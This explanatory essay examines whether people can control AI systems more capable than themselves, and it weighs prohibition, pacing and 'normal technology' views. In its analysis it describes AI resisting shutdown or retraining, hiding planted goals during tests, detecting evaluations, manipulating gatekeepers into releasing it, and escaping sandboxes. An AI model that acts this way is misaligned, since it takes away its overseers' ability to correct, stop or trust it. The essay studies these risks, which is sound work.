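# Whether humans can keep control of AI systems that outperform them, and the case for coordinated development

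## What it means to control a machine that outperforms people

The people responsible for an AI system control it if they can find out what it is doing, correct it and stop it, even if its behaviour works against this. Controlling a program that does everything worse than its operators is mostly ordinary engineering, but it is much less clear whether operators can keep control of a program that outperforms them at the relevant tasks. Mathematicians raised this question in the 1950s, when no machine was close to outperforming people in this way. By 2026, senior figures at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, were raising it too.

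Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, argued in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no laboratory had solved the problem of controlling AI systems that outperform people well enough to keep scaling up its models responsibly at full speed for much longer. People who share his concern disagree about the remedy. Some would not build such systems at all. Others want a coordinated slowdown, in which rival companies, and perhaps rival states, agree to limit how fast their models advance so that safety work can keep up. Still others would leave each developer to answer for its own systems. Some researchers doubt that greater ability threatens control.

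Much of this disagreement depends on terms that people use loosely. Oversight means checking an AI system's work and conduct, whether people do this themselves or rely on tools and other AI systems they trust. Control requires both the information that oversight provides and the power to act on it. Alignment means getting the system to try to do what its developers and users would approve of, and misalignment is a failure to achieve this. A misaligned system may do little harm while its operators can see what it is doing and switch it off. A perfectly aligned system might need no control, though it is hard to see how anyone would know it was aligned without oversight. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether the system tries to accomplish the goal it is given, from value alignment, which is whether it holds to general principles when its orders are unclear or conflicting, or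 when the situation is new.

The capability gap is how far an AI system's ability exceeds its overseer's on the tasks that matter for oversight. For example, there is a gap if the system writes code its overseer cannot follow, but not if it only writes better sonnets.

Official definitions are similar. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first edition of a scientific review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it if it acts in unwanted ways. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (wording from *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025)).

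*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes definitions of this kind, arguing that even long discussions of loss of control rarely establish what control is. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it. For example, a court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence has lost some control, even though no superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) was involved. The dispute over slowing AI development mostly concerns the narrower question of control over the AI system itself, but two of the paper's observations apply there as well. Control comes in degrees and at different levels, and it always belongs to a particular person or group, so one group may keep it while another loses it.

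### Turing, Wiener and Good

People worried about machines taking control before computers existed. The timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) begins in 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world and recommended destroying them all. It also includes a 1951 argument by Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control.

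Turing also considered the off switch that year. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a passage in which he supposed that people might keep the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", though he thought that even then the species should feel greatly humbled. The suggestion that people might keep control seems inconsistent with his other remark, that they should expect to lose it.

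Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described how people could lose control of machines that are faster than they are, even if the machines are no cleverer. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he granted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, sooner or later. But if they understand it only after it has finished its task, their criticism comes too late to matter, just as a driver may see a wall too late to stop. Wiener concluded that people who start a process they cannot interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

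The third early statement came from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. People now use the term recursive self-improvement for this process, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable systems, and those systems then do the research faster.

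*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition quoted in full in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. According to Gizmodo, later writers almost always leave out both the opening sentence and the condition. The condition is strange because people would have to rely on the machine for advice on controlling it. That advice is useful if the machine is docile, but otherwise people have no particular reason to trust it.

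### Four powers in one word

Control of an AI system consists of four abilities: knowing what it does, judging whether that is good, correcting it, and stopping it. A person can have some of these abilities without the others.

Wiener uses locomotor ataxia to illustrate a missing power of knowing. A patient with this disease may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up, because the patient gets no signals about the body's position. An operator who has a working off switch but no idea what the machine is doing is in much the same position. Developers of current AI systems rely heavily on reasoning monitoring, which means reading the step-by-step text that a model writes before it answers or acts. Pachocki calls this OpenAI's primary bet for checking its alignment methods, but reports that the company's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing".

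Judging a machine's work is harder than knowing what it did, because an overseer can have a complete record and still be unable to tell whether the work is good. Scores help only if they measure the right thing. Wiener imagined a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices national survival, and an overseer who watches only the points will see a success. AI training today has a milder version of this problem. According to Pachocki, current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to measure, and the results of large training runs become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable.

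Correcting a system means changing what it does next, by instruction or further training, without discarding it. One common method scores a model's actions against a written set of principles and rewards it accordingly. Pachocki considers this method very effective in the average case but brittle in situations that training didn't cover. The essay's example is a 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people to gain access but violated the spirit of their training in other ways.

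Cutting a machine's power requires no understanding of the machine, but it does require knowing when to cut it. In Wiener's example, someone programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity. The owner could halt the machines at any moment, but learns six months too late that it was time to do so and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles. Good later raised a different difficulty in a 1970 passage that lukeprog reproduces. An ultraintelligent machine recommends its own operators, suggests paying them well, and picks older men who do not worry about losing their jobs. Then it replaces them with robots. In the early part of this story, nobody disables the switch by force, and each step could pass for sensible advice.

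The four powers correspond roughly to what Chin and colleagues call the control loop, which repeats sensing, decision-making and intervention until the goal is reached. Knowing is sensing, judging is part of decision-making, and correcting and stopping are both interventions. Their framework also requires "requisite variety", which is enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. For example, a regulator with one inspector for ten thousand factories has a control loop but lacks requisite variety.

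The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes "active" loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, from "passive" loss. Passive loss happens when people hand important decisions to systems that are too opaque or too fast to check meaningfully, or when they come to trust the systems and stop checking them.

### Why a chess engine stays under control

Superior ability does not by itself cause any of these failures. Stockfish, a free chess program, is stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware, according to its developers. TechSpot puts its rating at around 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest player in history.

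Chess uses the Elo scale, on which a difference in rating translates into an expected result. A player who is $d$ points weaker can expect a share of $1/(1+10^{d/400})$ of the points. For $d = 800$ that is 1/101, so Carlsen at his peak would score about one point in a hundred games, with a draw counting as half. (Engines earn their ratings mainly against other engines, so the comparison with human ratings is rough.)

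Yet anyone with a laptop controls Stockfish completely. The owner sees every move, can change the settings or go back to an older version, and can close the program at any time. Version 19 even prints an error and terminates itself if it receives an invalid position or command. The owner mostly can't judge the engine's moves, since it evaluates them far better than the owner does. This matters little because the rules of chess settle who has won, a beginner can recognise checkmate, and a bad move loses only one game. Elite chess therefore continues, with top players using engines to prepare and tournament rules banning them during play.

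After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, the checkers programs of 1960 could beat the people who had programmed them, and Wiener thought that they had escaped the "completely effective control" of their makers. They had in the sense that the programmers could no longer foresee their moves, but the programmers could still turn them off. Much of the modern dispute is about whether people who lose the ability to foresee what a machine will do eventually lose the ability to stop it too.

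A chess engine that outplays its owner still cannot stop the owner from closing the program. However strong it is, the engine only evaluates positions on the board. Being shut down is not one of those positions, and no legal move can prevent it.

### When the system acts in the world

The systems that AI companies are trying to build have no such boundary. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, with every interface available to a person who works remotely. It could browse the internet, order materials, direct experiments and give instructions to people. In January 2026 Amodei thought such a system could be one or two years away, or considerably further. Its mistakes would not be confined to a game board, and some could not be undone. Its supervisors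 and the computers it runs on would be part of the world it acts in.

The length of a task also matters. Amodei's powerful AI works alone for hours, days or weeks at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the computers that trained it can run millions of copies. In an eight-hour day, a single copy would do 80 to 800 hours of human work, or two to twenty working weeks. Wiener's problem of time scales applies here, because a person reviewing that work at human speed would fall behind within hours. In practice, people would have to review a sample or let other AI systems do the reviewing.

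A system that talks and works with people can have a fairly good representation of its overseers, including when they are checking it, whereas the chess engine Stockfish has no representation of its owner. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models had more commonly begun to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use if the system can tell that it is being tested. Pachocki expects some agents to pursue their own objectives and to bargain with, trick or blackmail people.

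Companies already supervise employees who act in the world, work unobserved for weeks and understand their managers very well, and many of these employees are cleverer than their managers. Wiener's comparison was to a clever Greek philosopher enslaved to a less intelligent Roman. Wiener supposed that the slave must often have dominated his master's actions rather than obeyed his wishes, because complete subservience and complete intelligence are incompatible. We cannot tell from definitions which comparison fits AI better.

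### Where AI stood against people in 2026

AI ability is uneven, or "jagged", as Bengio and colleagues call it, so a system can outperform people at one task and fall short at another. In February 2026 they reported that leading systems had reached gold-medal performance on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the top contest for school students, while systems of the same generation still struggled to count the objects in an image or recover from basic errors in a long piece of work. In experiments on influence, AI had matched people but not surpassed them, with AI-generated text that could be as effective as text written by people.

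Such assessments quickly become outdated. The same review reported that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a human about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. By September, Pachocki was describing models that carry out research projects and are "starting to push the boundaries of science". The essay's strongest comparison with humans is in computer security, where Pachocki wrote that models were "becoming superhuman" at breaking into computer systems and getting out of them. Fortune (2026) slightly overstated this claim by reporting that the models already have this ability.

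Some of the unevenness comes from developers' choices about what to work on. In September, OpenAI believed it could make its models better at mathematics research by concentrating on it, but it prioritized automating AI research and alignment research.

Pachocki's main point about unevenness is that it offers little protection. An AI system need not match all human capabilities to be very useful or very dangerous; "it just needs to surpass enough of them". In *An Alien Mind*, a commentary on the essay, Mowshowitz (2026) went a step further, arguing that a system need not be better at everything to make itself better at everything. That loosens Good's definition considerably. Good's machine surpassed people in all intellectual activities and therefore in machine design, but skill at machine design alone might be enough for an intelligence explosion.

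Whether people can control a system therefore depends on which of its abilities exceed theirs. Developers confine the systems they test inside isolated computers, so a system skilled at breaking out of them would be harder to stop, even if it had trouble counting objects in a photograph. Overseers also cannot easily measure how far ahead a system is. Pachocki writes that as AI passes people on more dimensions, it becomes increasingly difficult to understand exactly how capable it is.

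## The argument that control fails as machines pull ahead, and the call not to build them

People who expect control to fail have put their argument in many ways, but most versions use the same four premises:

1. Overseers cannot reliably judge work that they could not have done themselves.
2. A system with goals of its own has reason to avoid correction and shutdown.
3. A more capable system is better at finding the gaps in any restraint.
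4. Training does not reliably give a system the goals its developers intended.

Proponents of this argument conclude that if developers use present methods to build systems far more capable than their overseers, the overseers will no longer be able to correct or stop those systems.

The claims about judging work and finding gaps compare the system's abilities with those of its overseers. The claims about avoiding correction and about training concern its motive, meaning the outcome it works towards.

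Neither pair is enough alone. A system might be able to get around every restraint but have no reason to. Stockfish, for example, does nothing to stop its owner from closing it. A system that resists shutdown but can't get past a password is only a nuisance, and its developers can study and retrain it.

In fact, dropping any one premise gives developers a way out. If overseers could judge the work, they might notice wrong goals while the system was still weak enough to retrain. If training reliably produced the intended goals, developers could make acceptance of correction one of them. Wrong goals would be an ordinary bug if the system had no reason to protect them, and motive would matter much less if restraints held against any level of skill. (Passive loss of control requires no motive in the machine.)

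The claim about judging work is too strong. Some results, like checkmate, are easy to check however hard they were to reach, and computers can check proofs that no person could have found. The claim is more plausible for work that has no easy test, such as a ten-year research plan or a large program with a carefully hidden flaw. Researchers can study how much such work matters through experiments in which weaker overseers supervise stronger systems.

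### Bostrom's two kinds of control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom devoted much of *Superintelligence* (2014) to what he called the control problem, the question of how people can ensure that a machine "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" acts in their interests. His remedies either limit what the machine can do or shape its motives. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) summarizes both kinds.

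Capability control limits what an AI system can do. Developers might confine it by giving it few sensors and ways to act, give it inferior hardware or data, make it depend on rewards that people hand out, or set tripwires that shut it down automatically. Motivation selection shapes its goals. Developers might program ethical principles into it, teach it to stay within set limits, give it a procedure for choosing better moral rules, or add AI to something already benign, such as a human brain.

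Bostrom's scenarios show how each remedy could backfire. A system told to maximize happiness might find it more efficient to destroy all life and run fast simulations of happy thoughts. A system that works for rewards might calculate that people will withhold the rewards or fail to notice that it has met its targets.

An AI system completely sealed off from the outside world may be safe, but nobody can benefit from it. Once operators let the system answer questions, it can influence them. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2002 "AI-box" experiment, a person played the AI and tried to talk a gatekeeper into releasing it. Alfonseca and colleagues take the result as evidence that even a system confined to answering questions could manipulate people into letting it out. One proposed fix is to allow only yes-or-no answers, but this would make the system much less useful.

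These scenarios are thought experiments. They show that a restraint can fail, but not how often, or whether several imperfect restraints would fail together. The conclusion follows only if a sufficiently capable system would get past all of them.

### Russell's gorillas and the off switch

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares humanity's position with that of gorillas. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their fate now depends mostly on what people do, because people are more intelligent. People did not have to hate gorillas for this to happen. The comparison illustrates the part of the argument about ability but is of little help with the part about motive, because gorillas did not design humans, train them or test them before release.

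Russell argues that a machine needs no survival instinct to resist shutdown, because almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a different kind of goal would remove that reason.

In their game, a robot has a plan whose value to a human is $U$. The robot's goal is to maximize value for the human, but it is uncertain what $U$ is. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the plan and wait while the human decides whether to press the switch. If $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human lets a plan of value $U$ go ahead, the robot's incentive to wait is

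$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\},$$

which is the expected value of waiting minus that of the better alternative. A perfectly rational human blocks exactly the plans with negative value. Waiting then filters out the bad cases at no cost, so $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is strictly positive if the robot thinks that the plan might be good or might be bad.

For example, suppose the robot gives its plan an 80% chance of being worth +10 and a 20% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth $8 - 2 = 6$ on average. Waiting for a human who never errs is worth 8. Suppose instead that the human makes the right decision with probability $q$, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth $10q - 2$, which is more than 6 only if $q$ is above 0.8. If the robot is 99% sure of its plan, $q$ has to be above 0.99. In this simple case, the robot should defer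 only to a human who is right more often than the robot is.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. They again find that the robot's incentive to defer shrinks as the human becomes less reliable or the robot becomes more certain, and that it can turn negative. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) contains a related proof that, when the human's rationality is limited, the machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

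These results weaken the premise about avoiding correction, since they describe a capable machine that has no reason to avoid it. But they offer less reassurance as the capability gap grows, because a system that judges people's interests better than they do has little to gain from asking them. A system that is wrongly confident in its judgment will bypass people when they most need to switch it off. The game also assumes a robot that aims at the human's good and is suitably unsure what that is, and according to the premise about training, nobody knows how to produce one reliably.

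### Yudkowsky and Soares

The bleakest version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and Nate Soares leads as president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that sufficiently smart AI systems will develop goals that conflict with people's, and that a superintelligence would easily win the conflict. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) presents loss of control as the default outcome in their account.

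*The Problem* (2025), a shorter text from MIRI, argues that AI progress will not stop at human-level ability, and that doing long, difficult tasks in a surprising world is essentially the same as pursuing goals. MIRI calls a system's behavior goal-oriented if the system keeps changing the world in ways that lead to a particular long-term outcome, whether or not it has desires or emotions. MIRI's example is the chess engine Stockfish, which replans around whatever its opponent puts in its way. A system that works like this in the outside world would treat human interference, shutdown, and changes to its goal as obstacles. So a system that becomes powerful before it has the right goal has reason to resist the retraining that would correct that goal.

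The chess engine Stockfish supports both sides of this argument. It pursues checkmate as persistently as any system MIRI describes, but its owner keeps control because it can only act within a chess game. MIRI's argument therefore depends on systems having broad goals and broad abilities as well as persistence. MIRI expects future systems to have this breadth because companies are deliberately building AI to carry out long tasks in the real world.

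MIRI argues that developers "grow" AI systems rather than design them. Developers write the learning algorithm, which produces a network they do not understand in detail. MIRI distinguishes outer alignment, which is choosing the right goal, from inner alignment, which is getting any chosen goal into the system at all. It considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem and supports this with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans only for reproductive success, but they ended up with substitutes such as a taste for sugar and fat, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food.

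The analogy shows that training for a simple target can produce a different goal. But developers can, at least to some extent, inspect their products and change course on purpose, which natural selection could not do. MIRI argues that neither ability helps enough. Rejecting candidate systems whose internal reasoning looks dangerous may drive such reasoning "underground". MIRI cites Anthropic's Sleeper Agents experiment from January 2024, in which a model with secret instructions kept them secret during evaluations and calculated, incompetently, when to lie. Because the researchers planted the instructions themselves, the experiment is evidence that tests can miss a bad goal, but not that ordinary training creates one.

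Engineers usually learn by failing and trying again. MIRI argues that many alignment problems don't appear in systems too weak to be dangerous, so developers will have to solve them on the "first critical try". It compares the available tests to judging whether a candidate would abuse great power by watching them use power in a board game. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive near-term policy response.

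### What the impossibility proof proves

Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no general procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people. This looks like a proof that control is impossible, and such a proof would make it unnecessary to argue about motives.

The proof uses Alan Turing's result on the halting problem, which is that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a perfect harm checker existed. For any program $T$ and input $I$, one could write a new program that first runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation, where it can hurt nobody, and then runs a routine that harms people. The new program reaches the harmful routine only if $T$ stops, so checking it for harm would show whether $T$ stops. Since no procedure can do that for every $T$ and $I$, a perfect harm checker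 cannot exist.

To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine can run any program with the state of the world as input, and has at least one harmful routine available. They call a machine containable if a control strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it run. No algorithm can do this in every case.

The proof is correct, but it covers arbitrary programs, whereas developers need to know about the particular program they have built. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes this objection in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Pythagoras's theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is predictable, and engineers have formally verified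 much larger programs, including an operating system. CSER adds that developers could in principle build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which argues that powerful AI cannot be confined, notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs.

The theorem also applies only to checkers that correctly classify every program as safe or harmful. A checker that rejects every program it can't prove safe will never let a harmful one through. But it will also reject many harmless programs, perhaps including all the useful ones, which is the same problem as with Bostrom's sealed box.

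Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge much of this, noting that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety and that approximate methods might bring the error rate close to zero, though never to zero. They doubt that formal verification can help with superintelligence, because it works only for restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains. They may well be right, but this is an engineering judgment and doesn't follow from the theorem.

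Control doesn't require complete prediction, because people who can watch a program and stop it in time don't need to know everything it will do. A particular system may still be too complex to understand or too fast to stop. Computability theory can't show whether it is, because that depends on the system and its overseers.

### The call for prohibition

If the four premises hold, the obvious remedy is not to build the machine. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publicly called for this in its short *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. It has no expiry date and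 doesn't specify who would judge the consensus or enforce the prohibition.

The signatories have little else in common. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, along with five Nobel laureates. Other signatories include Steve Bannon; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti; and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The institute has counted 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them through the campaign group Ekō.

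The signatories describe the statement differently. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that, according to its own developers, might cause human extinction. The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power people could neither understand nor control, but that doesn't follow from the definition, which mentions only ability. The text accompanying the statement defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release Hardin wrote says "most", which would bring the prohibition into force considerably earlier.

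The institute also published a poll of Americans, in which 64% said superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summed this up as 95% of Americans not wanting a race to superintelligence. The 5% figure doesn't support that, because someone can dislike the lack of regulation and still want to reach superintelligence first. The 64% figure, still a clear majority, is better evidence of opposition to a race.

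Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed slowing the improvement of AI capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing down does not remove the danger when nobody knows where the edge is, and concludes, "You need to stop the car!"

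Amodei later promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Häggström calculates that these waits would total 84 days if six more generations separate today's models from one that Anthropic can no longer stop, and he thinks six may be an overestimate. Amodei would like competitors to adopt a longer wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which would total 12 to 18 months over six generations. Either delay is useful only if people learn something in that time that changes what happens at the end of it.

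The strongest reason to prefer prohibition to pacing is that the extra months gained by slowing down may not be enough for anyone to find a method of training a controllable system. If nobody finds one, developers will build the same uncontrollable system at a later date. The statement's first condition instead sets what they must know before they build it.

Some supporters of a halt make a much less absolute argument than the statement does. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that getting to very low risk would require many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then negotiate an international deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

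Miotti (2026), founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* for a treaty on the ground that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. In September, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act without waiting for another "warning shot". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, worries instead about what happens if development succeeds. "Handoverism" is the plan of letting AI systems take charge, and Mowshowitz thinks that AI companies dislike it but have nothing better. Not building superintelligence is the only alternative Mowshowitz knows of that isn't at least as doomed.

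Supporters of the statement also think prohibition would sacrifice less than it seems to. Many of them want AI tools for specific problems in medicine, energy and education, and argue that such tools don't require a system that outperforms people at everything.

### From "nobody knows how" to "it will fail"

The weakest step in this case is inferring certain failure from present ignorance. Even if nobody now knows how to give a superintelligence the intended goals, someone may find out in time, or an imperfectly understood method may work. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei says he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

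An argument with several premises also requires high confidence in each of them. If the four premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, all four would hold about 41% of the time. Being 90% sure of all four would require being about 97% sure of each. This calculation is somewhat unfair to MIRI, since the premises are not independent, and if one holds, the others are probably more likely. But someone who gives each premise an 80% chance takes it seriously and would still be far from certain that "everyone dies".

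Nobody can predict in detail what a superintelligence would do, but MIRI argues in *The Problem* that this is no ground for optimism, because most of the goals it could have would be very bad for people. MIRI is right that it would be a fallacy to treat good and bad outcomes as equally likely. But counting possible goals helps predict the outcome only if training picks among them more or less blindly, and developers train systems on human writing and reward them for behavior that people approve of. How far this steers the result is disputed. MIRI itself concedes that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, and expects that there are ways in principle to build AI without the defects it describes.

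One can still argue for prohibition without that certainty. Hinton, who signed the statement, has said that he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and on another occasion that he actually thought the risk was above 50%. Even the lower figure would be intolerable for a bridge or a vaccine. But at 10%, the benefits of the technology and the risk that someone less careful builds it first matter much more than at 90%, so the decision depends on the drawbacks of a prohibition and whether it would hold.

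It also depends on how the scientific consensus could come about. If MIRI is right that the important problems do not appear in weaker systems, experiments on those systems cannot produce the consensus, and the prohibition would last until someone had a theory good enough to replace experience. If MIRI is wrong, the consensus would probably come from carefully building somewhat stronger systems and studying each one before going further, which is close to what the advocates of pacing propose.

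## The view that greater ability does not bring loss of control

Some researchers expect AI systems to become far more capable and people to stay in control of them. They mostly reject the premise that a more capable system will get around any restraint. If they are right, it matters much less whether training produces the intended goals, and people can keep control without a ban or a slowdown.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, give the fullest version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

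### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think that using the word "intelligence" blurs the difference between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is the ability to change one's environment. People today are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors but far more powerful, because they have better tools and knowledge.

In Narayanan and Kapoor's analysis, AI systems would escape control in two steps. Growing capability would give them power, and they would then use that power against people's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep growing indefinitely. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that power will follow, so they try to align the powerful systems that result. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent capable systems from acquiring that much power.

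This is a reasonable description of how organizations work. The smartest person in a bank may be a junior analyst who isn't allowed to move any money, because power in a bank comes mostly from permissions that other people grant. But some capabilities let their holder take permissions that nobody granted. One is breaking into computers, and Pachocki says AI models are becoming superhuman at it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. They consider chess a misleading example, because machines win there through speed, which matters in few real jobs. Where speed does matter, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers use narrow automation for the part that needs it, and people keep control of the whole. In many other areas, Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people already perform close to the limit and chance causes most of the remaining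 errors. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading others to act against their own interests. A clear and lasting AI lead at either task would count against their view, but it would not count against them if AI only matched trained people.

Comparing AI to "people who use AI" assumes that the people's AI works in their interest. Someone with an honest assistant may be a match for a rogue system, but has little or no help if the assistant came from the same training as that system and has the same fault. So the argument still depends on some alignment, or at least on some AI tools that people have good reason to trust.

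### Restraints that don't depend on trust

Narayanan and Kapoor say discussions of control tend to focus on two extremes, and they see more promise in the many methods in between, most of which engineers already use for other systems. One extreme is alignment, which leaves safety decisions to the AI system itself. The other is having a person approve every action, which gives up most of the benefit of automation and often leads to the person approving actions without scrutiny.

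Suppose a company has an AI agent that pays its invoices. The company doesn't need to know the agent's goals for the following safeguards to work. Under the security principle of "least privilege", the agent can only see invoices and submit payments. A circuit breaker halts all payments if the daily total passes a limit. The bank holds each payment for a day so that staff can reverse it, and auditors check a sample every month. If the monitoring software crashes, a fail-safe stops the agent.

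Each restraint covers some of the others' failures, so an AI agent would have to defeat several at once. This answers Bostrom's scenarios well, because the AI in them mostly defeats one restraint at a time. It works less well if the agent can find flaws in the software that enforces the restraints, because that single skill may then defeat all of them. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes the claims that control is enough without alignment, that AI will spread slowly, and that its progress has strict speed limits.

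### Slow institutions

New methods change the world only after companies build products from them and organizations learn to use those products. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades. Electric power hardly showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around the production line. The game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through much the same cycle of practice and learning, but they took over two decades because safety limited how quickly developers could expand each round of practice.

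More recent evidence comes from programming, the profession where AI capabilities are furthest along. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026, quoted by Willison) argue that the evidence is now good enough to reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it crosses some threshold of capability. They expect most other professions to be even better protected from layoffs, because programming has very few regulatory barriers.

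Organizations usually test a system on small decisions before giving it large ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible" might steal them. Its owner would then shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. (The example responds to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI system turns all the world's resources into paperclips.) But a system that behaves well until it has power would pass these early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, which developers can work on with AI's help and with access to the system's internals.

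*AI is not normal technology*, a critique that partly agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan's policy conclusions, points out that AI's impacts may arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. Slow adoption also gives incomplete protection. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan noted that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organizations to adopt anything. The same is true of an agent that escapes its developer's test environment. Slow adoption therefore protects better against passive loss of control, in which people gradually hand over decisions, than against active loss.

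### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, which means preparing society to withstand shocks and recover from them. For example, they recommend better email filters and browser protections against AI-written phishing emails, because a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Other measures include early warning systems, mandatory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, and AI tools that help defenders find flaws in their own software.

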